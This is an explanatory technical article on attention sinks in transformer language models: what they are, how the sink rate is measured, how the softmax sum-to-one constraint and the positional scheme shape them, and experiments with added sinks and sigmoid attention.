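# Attention sinks on the first token and their dependence on the positional scheme

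## What is an attention sink, and how is it measured?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from most of the tokens after it, in many of a transformer's attention heads, regardless of the text's content. The transformer is the design behind most current large language models, and attention is the operation that moves information from one token (a word or a piece of a word) to another. In a language model, the sink is usually the first token of the input. This is odd because the first token rarely carries much information about the rest of the text. It may be "The", or it may be a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special marker with no content that some models place before every input.

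Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues coined the name in 2023, in work on generating very long texts. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the condition that a sink must hold little information for the amount of attention it gets, since an informative token may deserve high attention. By that test, they also find sinks outside text-generating models, on separator tokens in BERT (an older model that reads text in both directions) and on patches of plain background in image models.

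### Attention, step by step

A transformer language model reads a sequence of T tokens and predicts the next token at every position. It first turns each token into a vector, called the token embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every position has its own. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

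An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at position i, a head computes three shorter vectors of length d_h: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Query and key determine how much attention goes where, and the value is what gets moved. For each pair of positions the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides it by the square root of d_h. This is the attention score:

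$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores of one query into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values, the sum of A_ij · v_j over all j up to i. A final matrix maps the outputs of all heads back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the result to the stream.

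The sum in the denominator stops at i because of the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without it, the model could read the token it has to predict. In practice, the mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

A query's attention weights always sum to one. If a query sees four tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.25. If one token scores 4 and the other three score 1, the first gets 0.87 and the others about 0.04 each, so a modest gap in score can give one token most of the weight. Because the weights must sum to one, a head also cannot attend to nothing. Many researchers think sinks originate from this constraint, since a head with nothing to add puts its weight on a token whose value vector barely changes the output.

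Most current models are pre-norm, meaning they normalise the residual stream before it enters each block. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The block's input therefore depends on the stream's direction but not its overall size. The stream itself is not normalised, so it can grow from layer to layer. This matters for sinks because they tend to occur together with a few very large coordinates in the stream.

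The matrix below shows the attention weights of one head on a five-token text, with invented numbers. Each row contains one query's weights, which add up to one, and each column shows the weights one token receives. The causal mask leaves the upper right empty.

| Query ↓ / Key → | The | cat | sat | on | mats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | **1.00** | | | | |
| **cat** | **0.80** | 0.20 | | | |
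| **sat** | **0.75** | 0.15 | 0.10 | | |
| **on** | **0.78** | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | |
| **mats** | **0.70** | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A heat map of the attention matrix has a bright first column and is dark nearly everywhere else. People usually mean this vertical stripe when they point to a sink in a picture. The top left cell is 1.00 in every head of every causal model, because the first token can attend only to itself.

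### Where position enters the computation

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formulas so far depends on word order, so swapping two earlier tokens leaves the weighted average unchanged. Designers therefore add positional information, and positional schemes differ in where they add it. The table follows the common notation that Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) use for six of these schemes in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. In this notation, e_i is the token embedding at position i.

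| Scheme | Input to the first layer | Query–key product | Position enters through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal absolute | $e_i + p_i$, with $p_i$ fixed | $q_i \cdot k_j$ | the residual stream |
| Learned absolute | $e_i + p_i$, with $p_i$ learned | $q_i \cdot k_j$ | the residual stream |
| Relative bias | $e_i$ | $q_i \cdot k_j + b(i-j)$ | the score only |
| ALiBi | $e_i$ | $q_i \cdot k_j - m_h\,(i-j)$ | the score only |
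| Rotary (RoPE) | $e_i$ | $q_i\,R_{j-i}\,k_j^{\top}$ | the score only |
| None (NoPE) | $e_i$ | $q_i \cdot k_j$ | the causal mask only |

An absolute position embedding is a vector for each position, added to the token embedding before the first layer. In the original transformer, the vector for position t is fixed and consists of pairs sin(ω_n t), cos(ω_n t), with frequencies ω_n that fall from 1 towards 1/10,000. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) learns its position vectors during training. In both cases the position is then part of the residual stream, so queries, keys and values can all depend on it.

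A relative bias leaves the residual stream unchanged and adds a number b to the query-key product that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The best-known version, in Google's T5, sorts distances into 32 buckets and learns a number for each. Distances below 16 each have their own bucket, longer ones share buckets that widen logarithmically, and all distances of 128 or more share the last one. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) instead subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, with a fixed slope m_h for each head. In a block of eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a query at position 64, the first token is 63 places back, so the head with the steepest slope subtracts 31.5 and the one with the flattest subtracts about 0.25.

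Most open models now use rotary embedding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates pair n at position i by the angle i·ω_n. Rotating two vectors by the same angle does not change their dot product, so position affects the dot product only through the offset j − i. The matrix R_{j−i} in the table applies the whole relative rotation in one step. The first pair rotates by one radian per position, while the last pair in a head with 64 coordinates takes about 47,000 positions to complete a circle. Rotary embedding does not change the lengths of queries and keys, and it does not rotate the values.

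A model with no positional scheme (NoPE) can learn token positions from the causal mask alone, because the third token averages over three values and the three-hundredth over three hundred.

Even when a scheme uses position only in the attention score, traces of position enter the residual stream once a head has used that score to choose what it moves. The schemes still differ in the input to the first layer, and the later sections depend on this difference. An absolute scheme gives the first position its own vector there, while under the other schemes nothing in that input sets the first position apart.

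### The sink rate

Early work on sinks showed heat maps, which do not scale to models with a thousand heads. Gu and colleagues replaced them with a count that most later papers have adopted. For a head h in layer l, take the average attention that position k receives from itself and from all later positions:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}$$

The head counts as a sink head for position k if this average exceeds a threshold ε. The sink rate is the share of such heads among all H heads in all L layers:

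$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{L\,H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right)$$

In the toy matrix above, the first column averages 0.81 and the second 0.12, so at the usual threshold of 0.3 the head has a sink only at position 1.

The threshold is a convention, and Gu and colleagues say that no principle determines the best value. They plotted the sink rate against input length for several thresholds and chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and makes the rate less sensitive to length than higher thresholds do. They then fixed the length at 64 tokens. Most sink rates in the literature are computed this way. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the same formula and threshold to Mamba, a recurrent design without ordinary attention heads, by computing an equivalent attention matrix for each of its channels.

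The input length must be fixed because, on short inputs, the rate also counts heads that have no preference for the first token. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see gives the first token a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third, and so on. Over T tokens, the average is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)/T. This is 0.07 at 64 tokens, far below the threshold, but 0.34 at 8 tokens, so the head counts as a sink head. It still passes at 9 tokens (0.31) but not at 10 (0.29). With three tokens, every head passes, even one that gives the first token no weight from later positions, because the first token can attend only to itself and that weight of 1 already makes the average 1/3.

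Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in real models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They tested sequences of a single repeated token, on which attention spreads out and no sink should register. With a threshold of 0.2, Llama-2-7B had a sink score of 0.96 on such sequences at length 16 and zero at length 64. Evenly spread attention gives the first token an average weight of 0.21 at 16 tokens, just over the threshold, so nearly all the heads counted as sinks. With a threshold of 0.3, the score on the same short sequences was 0.0001. The paper lists this sensitivity to length among its limitations and calls for a length-aware measure.

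A real sink can also fall below the threshold on a long input unless its lead in score grows. Suppose the first token outscores every other token by 3. It takes 0.87 of the attention weight against three competitors but only 0.24 against 63, where it would need a lead of about 6 to get back to 0.87. Gu and colleagues find that measured sink rates tend to fall with length, and fall more steeply under stricter thresholds. Rates measured at 12 and 2,000 tokens are therefore hardly comparable, and a rate reported without its input length is hard to interpret.

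### Other measures

The simplest fix for the short-input problem is to leave out the early queries. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) average only over queries from the seventeenth token onwards. A head that spreads its attention evenly then cannot score above 1/17 (about 0.06), however short the input is. Yang and Song keep the threshold of 0.3 and count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads score above it.

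Another approach drops the threshold and reports the mean attention share. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) calls this the sink mass, defined as the average weight on the first position over all heads, layers and queries except the first query. The paper cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, which sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average and 83% in its worst layer. Using the mean avoids putting 0.29 and 0.31 in opposite categories, but the result still has to be compared with a baseline, which is easy to get wrong. Rizwan and colleagues put the baseline for evenly spread attention near 1/T for T tokens, so a value of 0.5 at 160 tokens would be about eighty times an even share. Under the causal mask, though, early queries can attend to only a few tokens,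 which raises the baseline. Averaging 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/160 gives 0.029, so a value of 0.5 is about seventeen times an even share.

The table shows the first-position score, under these three ways of averaging, of a head that attends equally to every position it can attend to. Among these lengths, the score exceeds 0.3 only at 8 tokens, when averaged over all queries.

| Input length | All queries (sink rate) | Without the first query (sink mass) | From the 17th query |
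|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.25 | – |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.16 | – |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Another measure is which token gets the most attention in a head. Su and colleagues cite a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads. This doesn't show how far the first token leads, and a weight of only 0.15 can be the largest if the others are smaller. The survey's formal criterion instead uses the total attention a token receives from all queries. A token is a sink if its total exceeds a large multiple of the average, which one study sets at 1,000. Each query's attention weights add up to 1, so the average total is always exactly 1. No token in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens can therefore reach the threshold, and a token that takes half of all attention reaches it only in a text of more than 2,000.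 On short inputs, this criterion can miss sinks, which is the opposite of the sink rate's error.

All of these measures except the column total require knowing in advance which token is the sink. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the model OLMo-2 often concentrates its attention on punctuation, and that the sink rate misses cases where a head splits its attention between two sinks. The paper adds a measure of how concentrated the column totals are, which detects split sinks and sinks on tokens other than the first. Another measure, the mixing score, also detects sharp patterns that are not sinks, such as a head that always attends to the previous token, but it measures sinks less precisely.

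A sink rate averaged over all layers can hide where a change happens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured Llama-3.1-8B with and without its BOS token and got sink rates of 93.7% and 89.4%. When they excluded the first two layers, the rate was 95.4% in both conditions, so the whole drop occurred in those two layers.

### How common sinks are

Gu and colleagues measured sink rates for the first position on natural text cut to 64 tokens, with the threshold at 0.3. They found rates of 77% in GPT-2 XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Almost every head in LLaMA3-8B therefore gives the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. The sink depends little on the content of the text. Rates hardly differed across the 17 domains of the Pile, a training corpus that ranges from legal opinions to computer code, and sequences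 of randomly drawn tokens still gave 70% in GPT-2 XL and 91% in LLaMA3-8B. After chat training, the rate stayed at 99% in LLaMA3-8B and fell to 88% in Mistral-7B.

Gu and colleagues found sinks even in small models, including the smallest of the openly released Pythia family, which has 14 million parameters. Larger Pythia models have higher sink rates, but they did not see this trend in other families. The rate also depends heavily on the amount of training. When they trained their own model of about 60 million parameters, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and the final rate was 18%. Peng and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters that reached 36% after 20 billion tokens of text and 77% after 100 billion. Many experiments in the later sections use small models with short training, so their rates of 20% or 30% should be compared with these figures rather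 than with the 99% of LLaMA3-8B.

Two measurements from 2026, both using the 0.3 threshold, also distinguish between inputs with and without a BOS token. Kiya and colleagues averaged over 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens, and Peng and colleagues averaged over 1,024 samples of web text of up to 64 tokens.

| Model | Source | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Kiya and colleagues | 93% | 93% |
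| Llama-3.1-8B | Peng and colleagues | 94% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Kiya and colleagues | 99% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Peng and colleagues | 96% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Kiya and colleagues | 98% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Peng and colleagues | 87% | 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Kiya and colleagues | – | 82% |
| Pythia-1B | Kiya and colleagues | – | 73% |

The gaps are there because Qwen and Pythia do not put a BOS token before their inputs. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two groups agree to within three points even though they used different texts. For Mistral with the BOS token, they differ by eleven points, so a ten-point difference between two papers may not reflect a difference between the models. But both groups find that the share of Mistral's heads with a sink falls sharply without the BOS token, so a statement like "98% of Mistral's heads have a sink" is true only for inputs that begin with that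 token.

Attention sinks also appear in designs that depart from the standard transformer. Jamba, which has one attention layer in every eight and Mamba layers in between, scored 88% in Gu and colleagues' test. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a method in which each query attends to only a selected part of the context, and finds that many heads still put a noticeable share of their attention on the start of the sequence, even when nothing forces the selection to include it. When the developers added a separate, learned sink, some heads moved their attention there and others kept it on the first token. The developers left the learned sink out of the final model.

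## Why does a head attend to a token that tells it nothing?

The most common explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, even when no token is relevant. A head that links objects to their verbs, for example, has nothing to link at a comma, so it puts most of its weight on a token with a small value vector and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this a no-op, a programming term for an instruction that changes nothing. The idea began in 2019 as a guess about BERT, and several groups have since tested it by changing the attention formula and training new models.

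### A softmax head cannot output zero

If a head's query at the last position of a 64-token text matches none of the tokens, every score is 0. Each token then gets a weight of 1/64, or about 1.6%, and the head outputs the plain average of the 64 value vectors. The attention block adds this average to the residual stream even though it has nothing to do with the current token.

Now suppose that one of the 64 tokens is a sink with score s and the other 63 still score 0. The sink's weight is

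$$A_{\text{sink}} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 63}$$

If the 63 other tokens each score 0, the sink gets 90% of the attention when e^s = 9 × 63 = 567, which is a score of about 6.3. If one of those tokens then matches the query and scores 9, its softmax term is e^9, or about 8,100, and it gets 93% of the attention.

| Case | Sink | Matching token | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sink, no match | – | – | 100% (1.6% each) |
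| Sink at 6.3, no match | 90% | – | 10% |
| Sink at 6.3, match at 9 | 6.5% | 92.8% | 0.7% |
| No sink, match at 9 | – | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The sink's score of 6.3 works as a threshold. Tokens that score well below it get almost no weight, and a token that scores well above it takes nearly all the weight. The sink therefore makes the head harder to activate, since a matching token needs a score of 8.6 to take 90% of the attention, up from 6.3 without the sink.

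The sink only helps if its value vector is small. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.05. If the sink receives 90% of the attention, it contributes a vector of length 0.045. The other 63 tokens together add a vector of length about 0.013 if their value vectors point in unrelated directions, and at most 0.1 if they all point the same way. When the match appears, the output has length about 0.93, roughly twenty times the dormant output. If the sink's value vector also had length 1, the head would add a vector of length 0.9 at every position where it had nothing to contribute.

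A head needs ordinary value vectors at most tokens and a small one at a token whose content it can do without. Small value vectors at every token would also produce a small output, but a token's value vector is the same for every query, so the head would have little to move when it found a match.

A constant value vector can work almost as well as a small one, because the rest of the network can learn to offset a vector that is the same at every position. Su and colleagues cite a measurement on LLaMA2-7B that fits this. In each head with a sink, the sink contributed nearly the same vector to all later tokens, with an average cosine similarity close to one.

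However, the output never reaches exactly zero, because a 100% share for the sink would require an infinite score. Raising the share from 90% to 99% takes a score of 8.7, and reaching 99.9% takes 11.1. As long as the remaining attention harms the prediction at all, training keeps raising the sink's score.

### The evidence from BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) proposed the no-op idea after mapping the attention of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each input contained two paragraphs, each followed by a special separator token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to these two tokens. Most inputs were 128 tokens long, so an even share would have been about 1/64.

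Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to a separator is a no-op for cases where the head's function does not apply. Heads with a recognisable function suggested this explanation. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks the right verb for 87% of the direct objects in a set of newspaper sentences. Words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator in this head. Separators might instead collect information about the whole paragraph, which other heads then read. Clark and colleagues doubted this because a separator that collected information would have to attend broadly to the paragraph, but the separators gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

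"What Does BERT Look At?" uses gradients to measure how much BERT's training loss would change if the attention to a given token changed slightly. For the separators, the gradients become very small from layer 5 onwards, which is also where attention to them becomes high. So attending slightly more or less to a separator hardly affects BERT's output.

A small value vector would produce this result, because the gradient for an attention weight is proportional to the value vector that the weight multiplies. The test shows that the separator contributes little, but that is only half of the account. It treats each weight separately, whereas in a real head any attention that leaves the separator has to go to other tokens. So it does not show that BERT's predictions would get worse if the head attended to ordinary words instead.

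Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, came to the same idea while working on quantization, which stores a model's numbers at low precision, for example as 8-bit integers, to save memory and energy. Quantization works badly if a few numbers are far larger than the rest. In BERT's last layers, more than 97% of these outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The coordinate with the most outliers belonged to one head, so they plotted that head's attention weights and value vectors. On some inputs, almost all the attention went to separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were small, so the head added only slight noise to the residual stream. On other inputs, some of the attention went to ordinary words, and the head updated only some of the tokens. They found the same pattern on background patches in an image model, although the value vectors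 there were not as close to zero.

Researchers later found small value vectors at the first token of text-generating models too. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the other tokens' are on average.

### Adding an artificial sink

If the first token serves only to absorb attention, a model should be able to use an artificial slot in its place. Gu and colleagues tested this by training versions of their 60-million-parameter model. In one version, they gave every head an extra learned key, called a key bias, that every query could attend to. They fixed its value vector at zero, so attention to it moved no information. They also trained a version with a learned value for the extra slot, one with an extra learned token at the start of the input, and one with only a constant vector added to each head's output.

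| Version | Sink rate on the added slot | Sink rate on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 18% | 3.73 |
| Key bias, value fixed at zero | 73% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Key bias, learned value | 73% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Extra learned token | 74% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Constant added to the output | – | 18% | 3.73 |

The sink moved entirely to the bias, and the model predicted text just as well. This is strong evidence that heads do not need information from the sink, because a slot with a value of zero cannot supply any. The last row rules out another explanation, that heads use the first token to add a useful constant to the residual stream. The models in that row could learn such a constant directly, yet the sink on the first token hardly changed. Heads instead seem to need a place to put attention.

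The share of heads with a sink also rose fourfold. Many heads without a sink on the first token used the artificial one, perhaps because a slot with a value of exactly zero is a better no-op than a real token. A model trained with the bias also depends on it. When Gu and colleagues removed the bias after training, no sink appeared on the first token and performance dropped sharply.

They then tested whether the sink's value has to be small by keeping the learned key and fixing the value at vectors of increasing length, with the length either all in one coordinate or spread evenly over all of them.

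| Length of the fixed value | One coordinate: sink rate on bias / first token | All coordinates: sink rate on bias / first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| 1 | 70% / 0.1% | 70% / 2% |
| 5 | 44% / 4% | 28% / 6% |
| 20 | 2% / 26% | 0% / 11% |

As the value grows, the bias becomes a worse place to put attention and the sink returns to the first token, while the validation loss stays between 3.71 and 3.73. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model cannot easily cancel the effect of a large fixed vector, so it learns a suitable key and value for the first token instead. In the second series the sink returns only partly, with the first token ending at 11%, compared with 18% in the unmodified model.

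### Removing the sum-to-one constraint

The other way to test the account is to change the attention formula so that the weights no longer have to add up to one. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. A sigmoid head can output almost nothing without using a sink. If all 64 scores are −10, each weight is about 0.00005, and the weights add up to about 0.003.

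Because the sigmoid also changes the shape of the function, Gu and colleagues trained a control that used the sigmoid but divided each weight by the sum of all the weights. The control had a sink, and the version without the division had almost none.

| Attention weights | Add up to one | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | 18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | yes | 30% | 3.74 |
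| Sigmoid | no | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one (another positive function) | no | 0.8% | 3.69 |
| Softmax, 1 billion parameters | yes | 45% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid, 1 billion parameters | no | 2.5% | 3.10 |

For the versions without normalisation, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum after training, only to compute the sink rate. The rates were low, so these heads do not prefer the first token even in relative terms. At one billion parameters, the sigmoid model had a slightly higher loss than the softmax model and remained stable when they trained it further on supervised examples.

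Softmax weights must be positive and sum to one, and both constraints seem to matter. Gu and colleagues also trained a model whose weights could be negative. It divided the weights by the absolute value of their sum, or by one if that was smaller than one. Its sink rate was 0.2%, although its loss was worse, at 3.85. When weights can be negative, a head can cancel one value vector with another. With softmax, a head can only keep unwanted values out by giving them almost no weight, so the remaining weight has to go to other tokens.

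Softmax-1, a variant described by Su and colleagues, provides similar evidence. It adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, and it reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. The added 1 has the same effect as an extra token with a score of 0 and a value of zero, so softmax-1 is a version of Gu and colleagues' key bias with the score fixed at 0. With softmax-1, a head can keep its output close to zero by giving all the real tokens scores well below 0.

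Bondarenko and colleagues stretched the softmax output slightly and then clipped it, so that small weights became exactly zero. In their BERT experiment, the best setting zeroed every weight below about 0.03. They trained on inputs of up to 128 tokens, and an even spread over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008, so a head could output exactly zero by attending to everything equally. The largest activation at the attention output fell from 735 to 20, and the model predicted masked words slightly better than before. When they clipped only the upper end, so that large weights became exactly one, the largest activation was still 741, so the reduction came from allowing exact zeros.

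But these experiments measured outliers, not the attention on particular tokens, and clipping didn't work on every model. In a small version of OPT, a text-generating model, clipping cut the largest activation from 340 to 63, but predictions got worse and another measure of outliers rose elevenfold. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this. Their other modification, a learned gate that can close off a head's output, worked better on OPT.

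### Active and dormant heads

The no-op account also predicts that the same head will attend to the sink on inputs where it has nothing to add, and to other tokens where it does.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, built a toy task in which they knew exactly when the model needed attention. Each sequence starts with a BOS token, followed by characters from an alphabet of 64. Usually, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. Three characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. After a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "at" is followed by another "a". A feed-forward block can learn the ordinary transitions because it needs only the current character, but copying requires attention because the answer is at an earlier position.

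Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on this task. At triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. At all other characters, it attended to the BOS token, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence. When they removed the head, the model failed at copying but predicted ordinary transitions as well as before. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, the model could still copy, but its other predictions were close to random. They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

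The model had solved both parts of the task almost perfectly after about 1,000 training steps. The sink kept growing long after that. The score of the BOS token levelled off only at around 100,000 steps, and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the BOS token has a score α and the M other tokens have a score of 0, as in the example with 63 tokens above. In this model, the two changes reinforce each other:

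- If the BOS token's value is small and constant, moving attention to it removes unwanted values from the output, so training raises α.
- If α is large, the BOS token's value enters the output almost undiluted at every non-trigger position, so training removes any part of it that affects the predictions.

The first effect becomes weaker as the sink grows, because there is less and less unwanted attention left to remove. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−2α), which gives

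$$\alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$$

after t units of training time. The attention that still leaks to other tokens then falls as 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as much training. The second effect leaves a value vector that adds the same amount to the score of every possible next character. This does not change the predicted probabilities, so here "constant" is as good as zero.

Guo and colleagues point out that the theory does not strictly require a sink. In their equations, the loss reaches its minimum at any value of α, even a small one, because the BOS token's value can be set to cancel what leaks in from the other tokens. The trained models still ended up with a large α. A likely reason is that the equations assume the same character counts in every sequence. When the counts vary, one fixed value cannot cancel the leak in every sequence, and a large α makes the leak too small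 to matter.

On the same task, Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not normalise. The model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, and no sink formed. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a task with a trigger in a known place. At every non-trigger position, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first position. A ReLU model with the same settings was about as accurate without attending to the first position. The paper also proves that, on this task, any softmax model with low loss must have a strong sink at the non-trigger positions.

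Guo and colleagues then found a head that switches in a real model, Llama 2-7B. This head, in layer 16 (number 25, counting from zero), attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on GitHub code. When they set its output to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This tests the no-op account more directly than an attention map does, because it shows that the head's output hardly matters when the head is dormant. They report that many heads depend on context in a similar way, but they chose this one because its condition is easy to describe, and the condition may be much less clear for other heads.

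They also tracked one layer of OLMo-7B across its published training checkpoints, using a single short prompt. Attention to the first token and the full stops rose quickly and then stayed above 90%, while the value vectors of these tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This matches the order of events in the toy model. Su and colleagues still list the cause of the shrinking value vectors as an open question for the no-op account.

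A head can also switch between attending to the BOS token and attending to useful tokens within a single prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied how Gemma-2 9B continues prompts like "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the expected answer is 7, and identified the heads that find and apply the extra "+1". Many of these heads attend to the relevant digits or equals signs at positions involved in the task, and to the BOS token elsewhere.

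Four heads in the last two layers, however, directly affected the answer even though they attended mainly to the current token and the BOS token at every position. A head that attends to the BOS token is therefore not always dormant. In heads like these four, the sink may take part of the attention and make the update smaller without preventing it.

### Why normalisation does not single out the first token

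The softmax formula explains why a head needs some token with a high score and a small value, but any token could fill this role because the formula does not depend on position. BERT and image models also use the softmax, but without a causal mask, and their sinks are not tied to the start of the sequence.

Gu and colleagues also moved the sink in text-generating models without changing the softmax. When they replaced the first two tokens of each training sequence with random ones, the sink rate was 14% on the second token and 2% on the first. When they let the first five tokens attend to one another and trained the model to predict only the text after them, the sink appeared on one of those five tokens, not always the first.

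The toy task cannot settle the question, because the BOS token always comes first in it and the simplified equations assume that this token is the sink. Guo and colleagues say that the causal mask makes training favour the BOS token. The first token is the only one that every query can attend to, but in a text of 64 tokens, 63 of the 64 queries can also attend to the second, so this difference alone gives the first token only a slight advantage.

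Another experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that being visible to a query is not enough to make a token a sink. They trained models in which each token could attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, called a window. Queries whose window included the first token still had a sink there. For later queries, the earliest token in the window typically did not become a sink. Mistral-7B, which also uses a window, behaved the same way. The softmax applies to the later queries too, so the difference must come from the first token's key and value, which the model has to make different from those of the same word in the middle of a text.

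## Does the network need sinks?

A sink can give a single head an off state without the whole network depending on it. Researchers have made three claims about the network, and often use the word "necessary" without distinguishing them. The first is that sinks are useful, meaning that a trained model handles text better with them than without them. The second is that they are necessary under softmax, so that any softmax model that performs certain computations must develop one. The third is that a good language model needs them whatever attention formula it uses. Evidence on one claim may not settle the others. For example, a sink-free model that predicts text well is evidence against the third claim, but if it uses a different attention formula, it doesn't test the second.

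### Over-mixing

The main argument that sinks are useful to the network comes from *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Attention moves information between tokens by averaging, and a deep model averages many times. If three tokens have one-coordinate vectors with values 0, 6 and 12, and each token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the values become 0, 3 and 6 after one layer and 0, 1.5 and 3 after two. After ten layers, all three are within 0.02 of each other. Barbero and colleagues call this loss of differences over-mixing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares it to stirring many colours of paint, which first form swirls and then become a single colour.

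Over-mixing can come from depth or from the length of the input. As layers are added, the vectors of all tokens drift towards their common average, as in the example. In a model without residual connections or nonlinear parts, their distance to the average shrinks exponentially with depth. In a long input, the last tokens become hard to tell apart. If the same word appears at positions 1,000 and 1,001, evenly spread attention gives it almost the same average both times, because one more token hardly changes an average over a thousand.

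The residual stream slows this down because each token keeps its own vector and only adds the average to it. A head that attends mostly to a sink adds almost nothing, so it hardly mixes tokens. The over-mixing argument therefore relies on the no-op from the previous section and adds a reason why a deep network would benefit from having many dormant heads.

Barbero and colleagues show such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mainly to the BOS token, whose value vector is the shortest in the text. A softmax sink can slow the mixing but not stop it. Lee points to a proof that graph neural networks with attention cannot prevent over-mixing, partly because softmax weights never reach exactly zero. These networks pass information between the nodes of a graph much as transformers pass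 it between tokens.

### The sensitivity bound

To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues consider how much the vector of token j after L layers changes when the input vector of an earlier token i changes slightly. They prove an upper limit:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^{L} \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

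Here ᾱ is the attention that one position gives another in a layer, summed over all heads, plus 1 for the residual connection if the two positions are the same. The constant C limits how much any single layer can magnify a change. Each term of the sum is one route from i to j that either stays at the same token or moves to a later one at each layer.

Suppose C is 1, the model has two layers with one head each, and the second of three tokens changes. The change can move to the third token in the first layer and stay there, or stay at the second token in the first layer and move to the third in the second layer. With evenly spread attention, the two routes sum to 1/3 × 4/3 + 3/2 × 1/3 = 0.94. If the second and third tokens each put 90% of their attention on the first token and spread the rest evenly, the sum is 0.05 × 1.05 + 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.11, about nine times lower. No route runs through the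 first token, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. A sink at a later position could pass on changes from the tokens before it.

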